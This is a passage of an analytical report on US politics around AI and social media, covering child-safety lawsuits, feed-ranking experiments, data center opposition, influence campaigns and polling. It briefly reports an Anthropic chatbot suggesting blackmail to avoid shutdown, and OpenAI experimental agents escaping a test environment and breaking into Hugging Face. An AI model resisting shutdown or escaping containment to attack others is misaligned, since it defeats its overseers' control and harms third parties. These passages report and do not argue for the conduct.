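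The Kids Online Safety Act is further along, though Congress has not enacted either bill. The House ignored the act in 2024 but passed its own version on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger package. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a different version, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The Senate's version would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). Campaigners object that the House's version has no such duty, and Senator Richard Blumenthal has called that version "dead in the Senate". Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee also advanced proposals on chatbots. This suggests that senators now treat social media and chatbots as parts of one problem.

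### The evidence of harm

Haidt begins his case against social media by pointing out that rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and suicide among American teenagers doubled or tripled after 2010, as smartphones and social media spread. Other things also changed in those years, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. But their measure combined social media with other screen use, and a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few children.

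Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, but the best-known one studied adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found a small improvement in well-being. In 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Meta makes a similar argument in court, saying that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

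The verdicts don't contradict these findings. The Los Angeles jury decided that negligence had harmed one woman, which can be true even if most users are not harmed. The New Mexico jury judged Meta's honesty as well as its effect on children.

Research on chatbots is newer and more limited. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of planning or considering suicide. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because people in despair may seek out a chatbot. In a 2025 trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also didn't include children.

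The transcripts in the lawsuits are stronger evidence of a narrower point, that chatbots have sometimes given dangerous answers to vulnerable teenagers. Companies can fix some of these failures. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' allegations may all predate it. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

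Rules for children can also reduce adults' privacy, because a company can't identify the minors without checking everyone. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this objection to the House package in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *kids act* page. He writes that the package disclaims any requirement to verify ages, but that its other provisions would push cautious companies to do so. Privacy also limited age checks in New Mexico, where Judge Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law kept him from making Meta demand personal data from children under 13. He instead told the company to improve the AI it uses to guess their ages.

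Not all privacy advocates oppose the campaign. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) praises the suit and argues that existing laws already apply to chatbots. Enforcing those laws may require less new age checking than the GUARD Act would, but it leaves companies to guess what a court will consider safe enough.

### Products for minors and frontier models

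Most of these rules limit what companies may offer to children. A developer can comply with California's companion law by adding reminders and a procedure for users in crisis, without changing how it trains its next model. Like the GUARD Act, the law restricts adoption and has little direct effect on the pace of development.

The cases against Meta could indirectly affect AI development, because the company pays for its AI models largely with advertising income. If Meta pays both the August settlement and the October privacy judgment in full, the total will be about $42 billion, or roughly 70 percent of its 2025 profit. It might then spend less on AI, but it could also borrow or cut other spending.

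Some of the newer lawsuits target frontier models. The eight states that sued in October want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. On 12 November, Platkin sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. His clients include the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with cyberattacks by AI agents and the danger of human extinction, and says the companies "must be stopped".

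Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the way it trains and tests models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI removes safeguards during training and failed to notice that its agents had escaped.

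These suits partly support the claim that opposition to social media grew into resistance to AI development. Platkin, the Heat Initiative and several of the attorneys general brought skills and legal theories from the fight over social media. But their main argument against frontier development came from the July attack, which had nothing to do with children or social media. The requests may also be hard for a judge to grant, because enforcing the order that the eight states want would require a court to decide whether a model is aligned with human values, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

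## How social media spreads opposition to AI

Social media can spread opposition to AI by persuading people or by helping existing opponents organize. Experiments on feeds have mostly studied persuasion, while reports from data center disputes mostly describe organizing.

### Engagement ranking

Platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X have far more posts than any user could read, so software has to choose which to show. In engagement ranking, a model trained on past activity estimates the chances that the user will click on, like, reply to or share each post. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

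The ranking code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a neighbor's garden and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. A post claiming that a data center will drain the town's wells might have a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. It scores about 0.30, so it ranks above the photo even though the user is half as likely to like it.

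Such a system can favor anger even if nobody designed it to, because people often reply to posts that annoy them and the software counts those replies as interest. Twitter's code also subtracted points for posts that a user seemed likely to hide or report, which limited the effect but did not remove it.

People who make videos and posts learn which ones the ranking promotes. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers the dangers of AI, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

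### Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

The main field experiments did not measure opinions about AI, so they show only how far a feed can change political opinions in general. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In one, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. In another, with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some participants. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that neither this nor showing people fewer reshared posts reduced polarized or extreme attitudes.

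A later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), may explain these results. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts they don't follow, or the chronological one. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had already been using the algorithmic feed. Switching to the chronological feed had no measurable effect on these users' politics, as in the Meta study.

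Turning the algorithm on did change some political views. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. They also gave 4.7 points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

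Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. Some participants started following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they switched back to the chronological feed. People who have used the algorithm for years may already follow such activists, so turning it off may make no difference. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

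The experiment did not change participants' party affiliation or their dislike of the other party. Their opinions about current news moved more easily, and opinions about a proposed data center are more like those than like party loyalty. It is therefore plausible that a feed could affect views on AI, but the experiment does not show that it would make those views more hostile. X's feed pushed people toward conservative positions in 2023, and the researchers did not record which way it leaned on AI.

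Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder feeds without needing a platform's permission. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign, moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed people's warmth toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites this method as evidence that ranking can affect polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 adults and reports a much smaller reduction in polarization, about 0.03 standard deviations.

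More variety in a feed can also backfire. Christopher Bail and colleagues had Twitter users spend a month following a bot that reposted opposing views. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) contrasts this with another experiment, in which exposure to opposing views reduced hostility.

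Feeds can therefore move some opinions by a few percentage points in a couple of months. A shift that size could decide a close local vote, but it is much too small to explain why 71 percent of Americans told Gallup they opposed building data centers in their communities, unless the effects build up over years, which short experiments can't detect.

### Data centers on Reddit

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, examined what people post about data centers on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion boards. They searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farms", and added posts from four boards whose names matched those terms. They removed posts about video games, posts with no comments and short posts that drew little interest. This left 798 posts and 102,328 comments from more than a decade, ending in January 2026.

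Two engineers labeled 300 of the posts by hand as in favor of data centers, against them or neutral. A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, then labeled the whole set. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.786 between the two engineers and averaged 0.656 between the model and the engineers.

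The model classed 246 posts as against data centers, 96 as in favor and 456 as neither. Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as favorable ones (43,946 against 5,154), partly because there were 2.6 times as many opposing posts. The average opposing post also drew 3.3 times as many comments as the average favorable one (about 179 against 54).

Reddit users paid less attention to favorable posts rather than disagreeing with them, as the posts did not attract an unusual share of downvotes. The weekly gap between the two sides also widened over the 86 weeks that Koyama and colleagues tracked. Their statistical tests show only that the numbers did not hover around a fixed average, which could also be true of a series that drifted at random. The tests therefore do not prove a lasting trend, although Koyama and colleagues treat them as proof.

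Among the opposing posts, 43 percent were about scarce water and electricity, and 34 percent were about secretive or disputed approvals. Another 13 percent were calls for political action, such as a pause in construction, and 8 percent were about who would benefit and who would pay. The most popular posts differed from this mix. The five phrases that drew the most votes and comments came from three news stories: Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, and a statement by the head of IBM that the industry's spending would never pay off.

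The comments under opposing posts were more technical, and their most popular phrases included "power plant" and "closed loop", a type of cooling. More opponents wrote about water and power than about Sanders's pause, but a politician who read only the top posts would think the pause was their main demand. This is consistent with provocative posts winning attention, although Reddit relies more on users' votes than on the kind of prediction X uses.

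Several choices in the method affect these results. A keyword search misses complaints that refer to a data center without using the search terms, and dropping posts with few or no comments makes the sample overrepresent posts that provoke discussion. The labeling rules count news of a rejected project as opposition, along with any concern about water, electricity, cost or health, so someone who wants a data center with better cooling is grouped with someone who wants no data center at all.

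The researchers also found problems among the 96 favorable posts and kept only 12 for closer analysis, because the others had no clear theme or did not belong in the category. The true ratio of opposing to favorable posts could therefore be higher or lower than 2.6 to 1. The model did not label individual comments, so the 43,946 comments under opposing posts include replies that defend data centers. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent the communities where companies build data centers, and some of the posts they quote are about Canada and Britain.

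### Facebook groups and TikTok

Residents who oppose a particular project are more likely to organize on Facebook. OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026) reports a count of 268 local Facebook groups against data centers in April 2026, with 360,000 members in 37 states. Membership had more than quadrupled in four months. By July there were at least 430 groups with over 525,000 members, according to The New Lede's *The Kansas community fighting data centers before they arrive* (2026).

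Both counts come from the Data Center Opposition Report, which was produced by campaign groups including Together Against AI (OK Energy Today, *Growing technology battles*, 2026). These groups have a reason to want large numbers. The totals may double-count people who belong to two groups, and joining a group takes only a click. Even so, such a high growth rate is hard to explain by double counting.

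The Express' *More data center proposals keep coming to PA* (2026) reports that Karen Feridun, a longtime environmental activist, started a group for Pennsylvania in January 2026. The group took two months to reach 500 members. It later gained more than 1,000 members in some weeks and passed 41,000, according to Good Good Good's *Data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania*. Feridun said she had never seen an issue attract so much interest. Her comparison is informative because she had used the same tools to organize around other issues.

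In Hermantown, Minnesota, opponents of a data center campus several times larger than the Mall of America found each other through social media. They then learned to protest and knock on doors, according to Fortune (2026). Facebook probably helped them act together sooner, but the project was on hold by January 2026 because of legal challenges to the city's environmental review.

TikTok spreads scenes from public meetings to people who weren't there. In one clip, Mark Mansfield, a landowner in Lee County, North Carolina, pounds the podium and tells his county commissioners that voters will throw them out. Townes (2026), in *I've Had Enough*, writes that Mansfield had never spoken at a public meeting before. His anger clearly had a local cause, which was development near land he had inherited from his grandparents. The video may have encouraged people elsewhere to go to their own meetings,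 but no one has measured that.

Some of the material in these networks is false or has little to do with the original complaint. A reporter for Fortune (2026) who visited five communities with large projects found that conspiracy theories had begun to drown out residents' real grievances in some Facebook groups. 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages, with names such as "Life in Texas", that post AI-generated pictures of fields where a farmer has supposedly mowed a message against data centers. Versions of the same picture appear for different states.

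The people running those pages seem to want advertising income. One page for fans of Alabama football took the story of a Kentucky woman who had turned down $26 million for her family's farm and changed her home state to Alabama. These content farms pick subjects that are already popular, so their posts about data centers are better evidence that opposition was widespread than that they caused it. Their pictures could still reach people who had not thought about the subject.

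### Disputed claims about water

Data centers' water use is often exaggerated, partly because reliable figures for individual sites are hard to get. On its campaign page *Stop AI Data Centers*, the Sierra Club writes that data centers "require up to 5 million gallons of water every day". Some very large sites may need that much on a hot day, but readers could easily mistake this maximum for normal use. A site that used 5 million gallons every day would use about 1.8 billion gallons a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, which is less than ten such sites would use.

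Estimates of water use also differ because only some include the water that power plants consume to supply data centers with electricity. The laboratory put that water at about 211 billion gallons, twelve times the amount data centers used directly. A campaigner who includes it and a company that leaves it out can both cite accurate numbers. National totals are also of little use for judging the effect on a dry county where a large data center shares its water supply with nearby houses.

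Water use depends heavily on the cooling method. Evaporative cooling saves electricity, while closed-loop systems recirculate their coolant and use far less water but usually more energy. Koyama and colleagues found that some of the most popular comments in their data came from a Reddit thread explaining this trade-off. Social media can therefore spread explanations as well as misleading numbers, at least among people who read that far into a thread.

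Companies could settle many of these arguments by publishing each site's water and power use. Amazon reports how many liters it uses per unit of electricity, which doesn't show how much any one data center uses. Microsoft and Google promised more detailed reporting in 2026, but Microsoft will report by region and Google by location, so residents will still struggle to compare one company's data center with another's.

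### Paid influencers

Both sides of the AI debate pay influencers. In April 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, a non-profit that supports the industry, offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter summary of Taylor Lorenz's reporting in WIRED, says the campaign targeted "left-of-center" audiences and did not disclose who was paying.

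In its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project called the advertisements deceptive. At the end of August, Build American AI announced a campaign for data centers that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and include paid advertising and "grassroots engagement", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

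The evidence for another campaign is circumstantial. In February 2026, right-wing influencers posted similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate large data centers, all within 27 hours. Johnston notes in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that the timing matched an earlier burst of posts against a different AI bill, in which two accounts made the same typing error. The posts look like paid coordination, but the evidence doesn't show who paid.

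On the other side, non-profits worried about catastrophic risks from AI have begun to fund creators. The Future of Life Institute has supported 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in California, required its members to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

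These numbers show that money can buy an audience, but they don't measure persuasion. The Seismic Foundation, which also works on AI safety, found that the public ranked human extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships, so creators have not yet made their sponsors' main worry a common one. The campaigns also didn't focus on electricity bills or zoning, which dominate local disputes, so they can explain little of the opposition to data centers.

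### Foreign influence operations

Supporters of data centers have sometimes blamed the opposition on China. Kevin O'Leary, the television personality behind a very large project in Utah, said in May 2026 that he had "irrefutable" evidence that local critics were working for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. NPR found in tax documents that one of the groups he accused, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in most of the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

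Some foreign influence operations do spread opposition to AI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) described a set of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity prices, which they posted on X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and rated the operation's impact at the lowest of six levels.

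Two months later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) covered the announcement for Axios, under a headline much stronger than the evidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 of the posts, all from January. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

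Linvill's search could have missed posts that used other words, and X has not said what the rest of the accounts did. The hashtag also appears in OpenAI's report, so OpenAI and X may have described parts of the same network. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* points out that outside researchers used to receive the data behind such announcements and could check how many people had seen the posts. It also notes that OpenAI and X both have a stake in the debate over data centers.

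The security firm Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) is broader, covering Russia, China and Iran. It counts roughly 700 mentions of data centers in those countries' state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day. Alethea describes the American opposition as real and homegrown, but warns that foreign amplification could disrupt projects. The firm told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact.

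Richards objects that most of Alethea's examples are American journalism that foreign outlets translated or reposted, including thermal footage of data centers first shown on PBS. The clearest fabrications, such as a fake TechCrunch article predicting an earthquake, concerned a data center in Armenia. Foreign governments may have reached more people through channels researchers can't see, and Linvill says he can't rule out secret payments to influencers. But the known operations were too small to have started the opposition, and most came too late.

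### Whether platforms create the opposition

Most Americans say they would oppose a data center nearby, so *Dream machine*'s idea that social media merely amplifies a loud minority does not fit data centers, although Reddit's most popular posts did exaggerate one part of the opposition. The idea may fit other complaints about AI better.

Opposition can also spread without social media. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, finds that restrictions become more common in neighboring counties after one county adopts them, and that residents without local news often hear of projects too late to resist. People may hear about a neighboring county's restrictions from a newspaper, a relative who lives there or a shared campaign group. But they may also find the newspaper article through a Facebook post, which makes it hard to separate social media from the other channels.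 Developers could also cause part of this pattern by approaching several counties along one power line.

On this evidence, platforms mainly speed up opposition that has other causes. A Facebook group lets residents find allies, share documents and fill a meeting within days, which matters when a council is about to vote. Platforms may also create some opposition where no company has yet proposed anything. The New Lede reported that residents of Douglas County, Kansas, were preparing for data centers before any had arrived, so they must have learned about the problem from elsewhere. But Kansas had also passed a 20-year tax exemption for such projects and had six active proposals, so residents could have expected one without social media.

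Koyama and colleagues propose linking online posts to permit records, to see whether discussion starts before or after formal opposition. A stronger test would compare similar projects in places with and without an active Facebook group. It would need to account for existing anger, which makes residents more likely to start a group.

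## What the public thinks of AI and how much it matters in elections

Most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it more. By November 2026, about three quarters of voters opposed building a data center in their own community. Far fewer treated either issue as a main reason for their vote.

### Opinion of AI since 2022

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then hardly changed. It was 50 percent in June 2025, when 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

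The share of adults who told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. In the later poll, about three quarters trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and most wanted the government to do more to regulate AI.

Americans had already lost much of their goodwill toward technology companies by 2022, but only a minority were mainly worried about AI. Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, when people could try the technology and its makers were warning about it. The distrust that social media had already created may have made people quicker to worry.

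The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026 (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Thirty-nine percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 18 percent expected a positive one. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. Neither opinion had changed significantly since the spring.

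Of the 13 areas of life in the survey, only medical research drew more hope than fear. Respondents were most negative about privacy and children's safety online. Both are also common complaints about social media, so attitudes to AI and social media may be connected, although a parent can worry about chatbots for reasons unrelated to social media.

People who used AI a lot were much less pessimistic about it. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Using AI may calm people's fears, or optimists may be more willing to use it.

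### Data centers and question wording

In March 2026, Gallup asked about data centers for the first time. The question was whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI in the United States (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Seventy-one percent were opposed (48 percent strongly), and only 7 percent were strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

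Annenberg's poll, unlike Gallup's, let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area, and in February and March only 49 percent were opposed. Much of the 22-point difference between the two polls probably comes from people with weak opinions who say no when they have to choose. When Annenberg asked its question again in the summer, 61 percent were opposed, and support had fallen from 21 percent to 14 percent. Because the wording stayed the same, this is better evidence of a real change than a comparison between different pollsters. A September 2025 poll found that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025).

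Opposition to data centers also depends on how close they would be to home. The pollster Alex Lundry collected 145 polls on the subject from 2026, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters. They split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town.

Extra information can move the answers further. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reported that net support rose 31 points in a May 2026 poll when voters learned that modern data centers recycle their water. Net support is the share in favor minus the share against, so a person who switches sides counts twice. A gain of 31 points could therefore mean that about one voter in six switched. The think tank gave voters one reassuring fact, but in a real dispute they would also hear from opponents.

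People give different reasons for opposing data centers depending on how a pollster asks. In an April survey, Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, and half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. In October, the polling firm TrueDot found that the most common reason was higher electricity bills (23 percent), followed by AI's harms and strain on the grid (15 percent each) and water use (13 percent). Pew had found in January that about four in ten adults thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, and nearly as many thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs. More people considered them good for local jobs than bad.

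Gallup's results cast doubt on the theory that electricity prices explain most of the opposition. People worried about the cost and availability of energy were only 8 points more likely to oppose a local data center than those who weren't (73 percent against 65). Worry about the environment made a difference of 26 points. But Gallup took its poll in March, before months of campaigning about electric bills, and TrueDot's later results suggest that cost became more important.

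Opposition to data centers is also partly separate from opinions about AI. Annenberg found that opposition rose 12 points in about four months while views of AI stayed the same. Heavy users of AI were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data center (60 percent compared with 64 percent), even though they were far more hopeful about the technology. Politicians who interpret a vote against a data center as a vote against AI may therefore misjudge many of those voters.

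### Preference and salience

Asking people whether they favor or oppose something measures their preference. Salience is how much the issue affects their vote. Suppose that 70 of a district's 100 voters oppose a data center and 30 want it. If 2 opponents and 5 supporters would change their vote over it, a candidate gains by supporting the data center, even though most voters oppose it. The 5 supporters might be electricians who expect to work on the site.

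Most Republicans in the November 2026 exit polls opposed a data center in their community but voted for Republican candidates anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Local ballot measures, by contrast, let people vote on an issue directly, so a position can win easily there without deciding many races for Congress.

Estimates of the share of voters who were thinking about AI or data centers range from 1 percent to more than half. The figures below come from Lundry, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

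| What the survey measured | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the person's vote | Cygnal, a Republican firm, after the election (Mills) | 1% named AI, the lowest of any option |
| Most important issue in the person's vote | TrueDot, 29 October, 1,952 registered voters (Lundry) | 3% named data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October (Reason) | 3% named AI data centers |
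| Importance of AI data centers to the vote | AP Voter Poll, November (Lundry) | About 25% called them crucial |
| Importance of AI and data centers to the vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll, November (Lundry) | 23% called them crucial and 33% a major factor |

The low figures come from questions where people must choose one issue, and the high figures from questions where they can call many issues important. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of people rated government corruption as a crucial or major factor and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living, far more than for AI and data centers. CBS also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but the two networks normally share one exit poll, so CBS's result probably isn't independent of NBC's.

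The AP Voter Poll was much larger, covering about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that roughly half called the cost of living and corruption crucial, about twice the share who said so of data centers. When voters could pick only one issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, PBS News reported.

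A TrueDot experiment shows how easily these numbers can be inflated. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked how much only if they said yes. Just 33 percent of that half reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but that can't explain the gap between two random halves of the same sample.

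Reason nevertheless argues that data centers mattered a lot. It says that the 3 percent of voters who named them as the top issue in October would have been close to zero in 2024, and that some of those who chose the cost of living were probably thinking about their electric bills. Reason adds that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so voters had little choice on the issue. An issue can change what every politician says without changing who wins. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a weak effect on the vote would then count as evidence that the issue matters.

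Lundry calls the midterms an "affordability election" in which data centers were the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited data centers. The evidence fits his reading best. Opposition to data centers was widespread and probably shifted some votes, but voters cared more about prices and corruption.

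### Support for AI regulation and distrust of social media

Several studies have examined what kinds of people want AI rules. For the largest recent one, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two invented policies. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave control to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so any difference in how often people chose safety-first and innovation-first policies must be due to that priority itself.

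People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for government control and international rules. The preference for safety appeared in every country studied, though in China it was not statistically significant. Americans preferred government control to self-regulation but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

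Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation", and used regression to see which characteristics were associated with agreement. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is risky. It had no significant association with trust in technology firms, trust in government or political ideology.

This seems to count against the idea that anger at social media companies produces support for AI rules, but the test has two weaknesses. The question about "tech firms" groups social media companies with businesses such as Microsoft. The regression also held perceived AI risk constant, so it would hide the effect if distrust of Facebook makes people want rules by making AI seem riskier. The survey also included no information about what regulation would cost, and the experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and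 war, so it can't explain opposition to data centers.

An earlier study used a different method on German data. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help to predict one another. The answers with arrows leading to a given answer are its "parents". The probability of any complete set of answers X₁ to Xₙ is then

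P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the only arrow to "wants legal requirements for AI" came from "thinks the EU's rules are too weak", for example, then knowing a person's age would add nothing once their view of the EU's rules was known. A program searched for the network that best fitted the answers without too many arrows. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the researchers combined the results into one network.

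Support for legal requirements was strongly associated with whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate, and with which parties they intended to vote for. The first result is nearly circular, because someone who thinks the rules are too weak will usually want legal requirements. The arrows in the program's diagram also don't prove causation, and part of the diagram reflects the assumptions of Cremaschi and colleagues, who barred the program from drawing any arrow into age or political orientation. The political result differs from the seven-country study's, perhaps because averaging across countries hides disagreements about AI between German parties.

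Neither study measured opinions of social media companies. No published survey seems to have measured distrust of those companies and support for AI rules in the same people while separating that distrust from general distrust. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same people about social media companies, other technology companies, and institutions such as banks and Congress. If distrust of Meta predicted support for AI rules among people with the same level of trust in banks and Congress, social media would probably have had an effect of its own.

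For now, the evidence comes from people who study or run campaigns. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a webinar covered by Mills that voters' frustration with AI was connected to their longstanding distrust of technology companies, particularly social media platforms. At the same event, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal said people in focus groups had wondered whether data centers would let companies collect more of their personal information, a concern that sounds like a complaint about Facebook. But Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, had heard something less specific from voters, who "felt like the world was spinning faster" and beyond their control.

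### Partisanship

Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans are, but majorities of both oppose having one nearby. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed, according to Lundry. Gallup found in March that 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

Republicans often support AI in general while rejecting a data center near them. An October 2026 CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found that nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause. But 40 percent of them opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 29 percent supported one.

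Opposition to data centers crosses party lines partly because noise, higher bills and lost farmland affect neighbors of both parties. Party leaders also haven't taken a consistent position for voters to follow. Trump promoted data centers while Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley criticized them, and Brookings found that candidates of both parties became more negative between 2024 and 2026.

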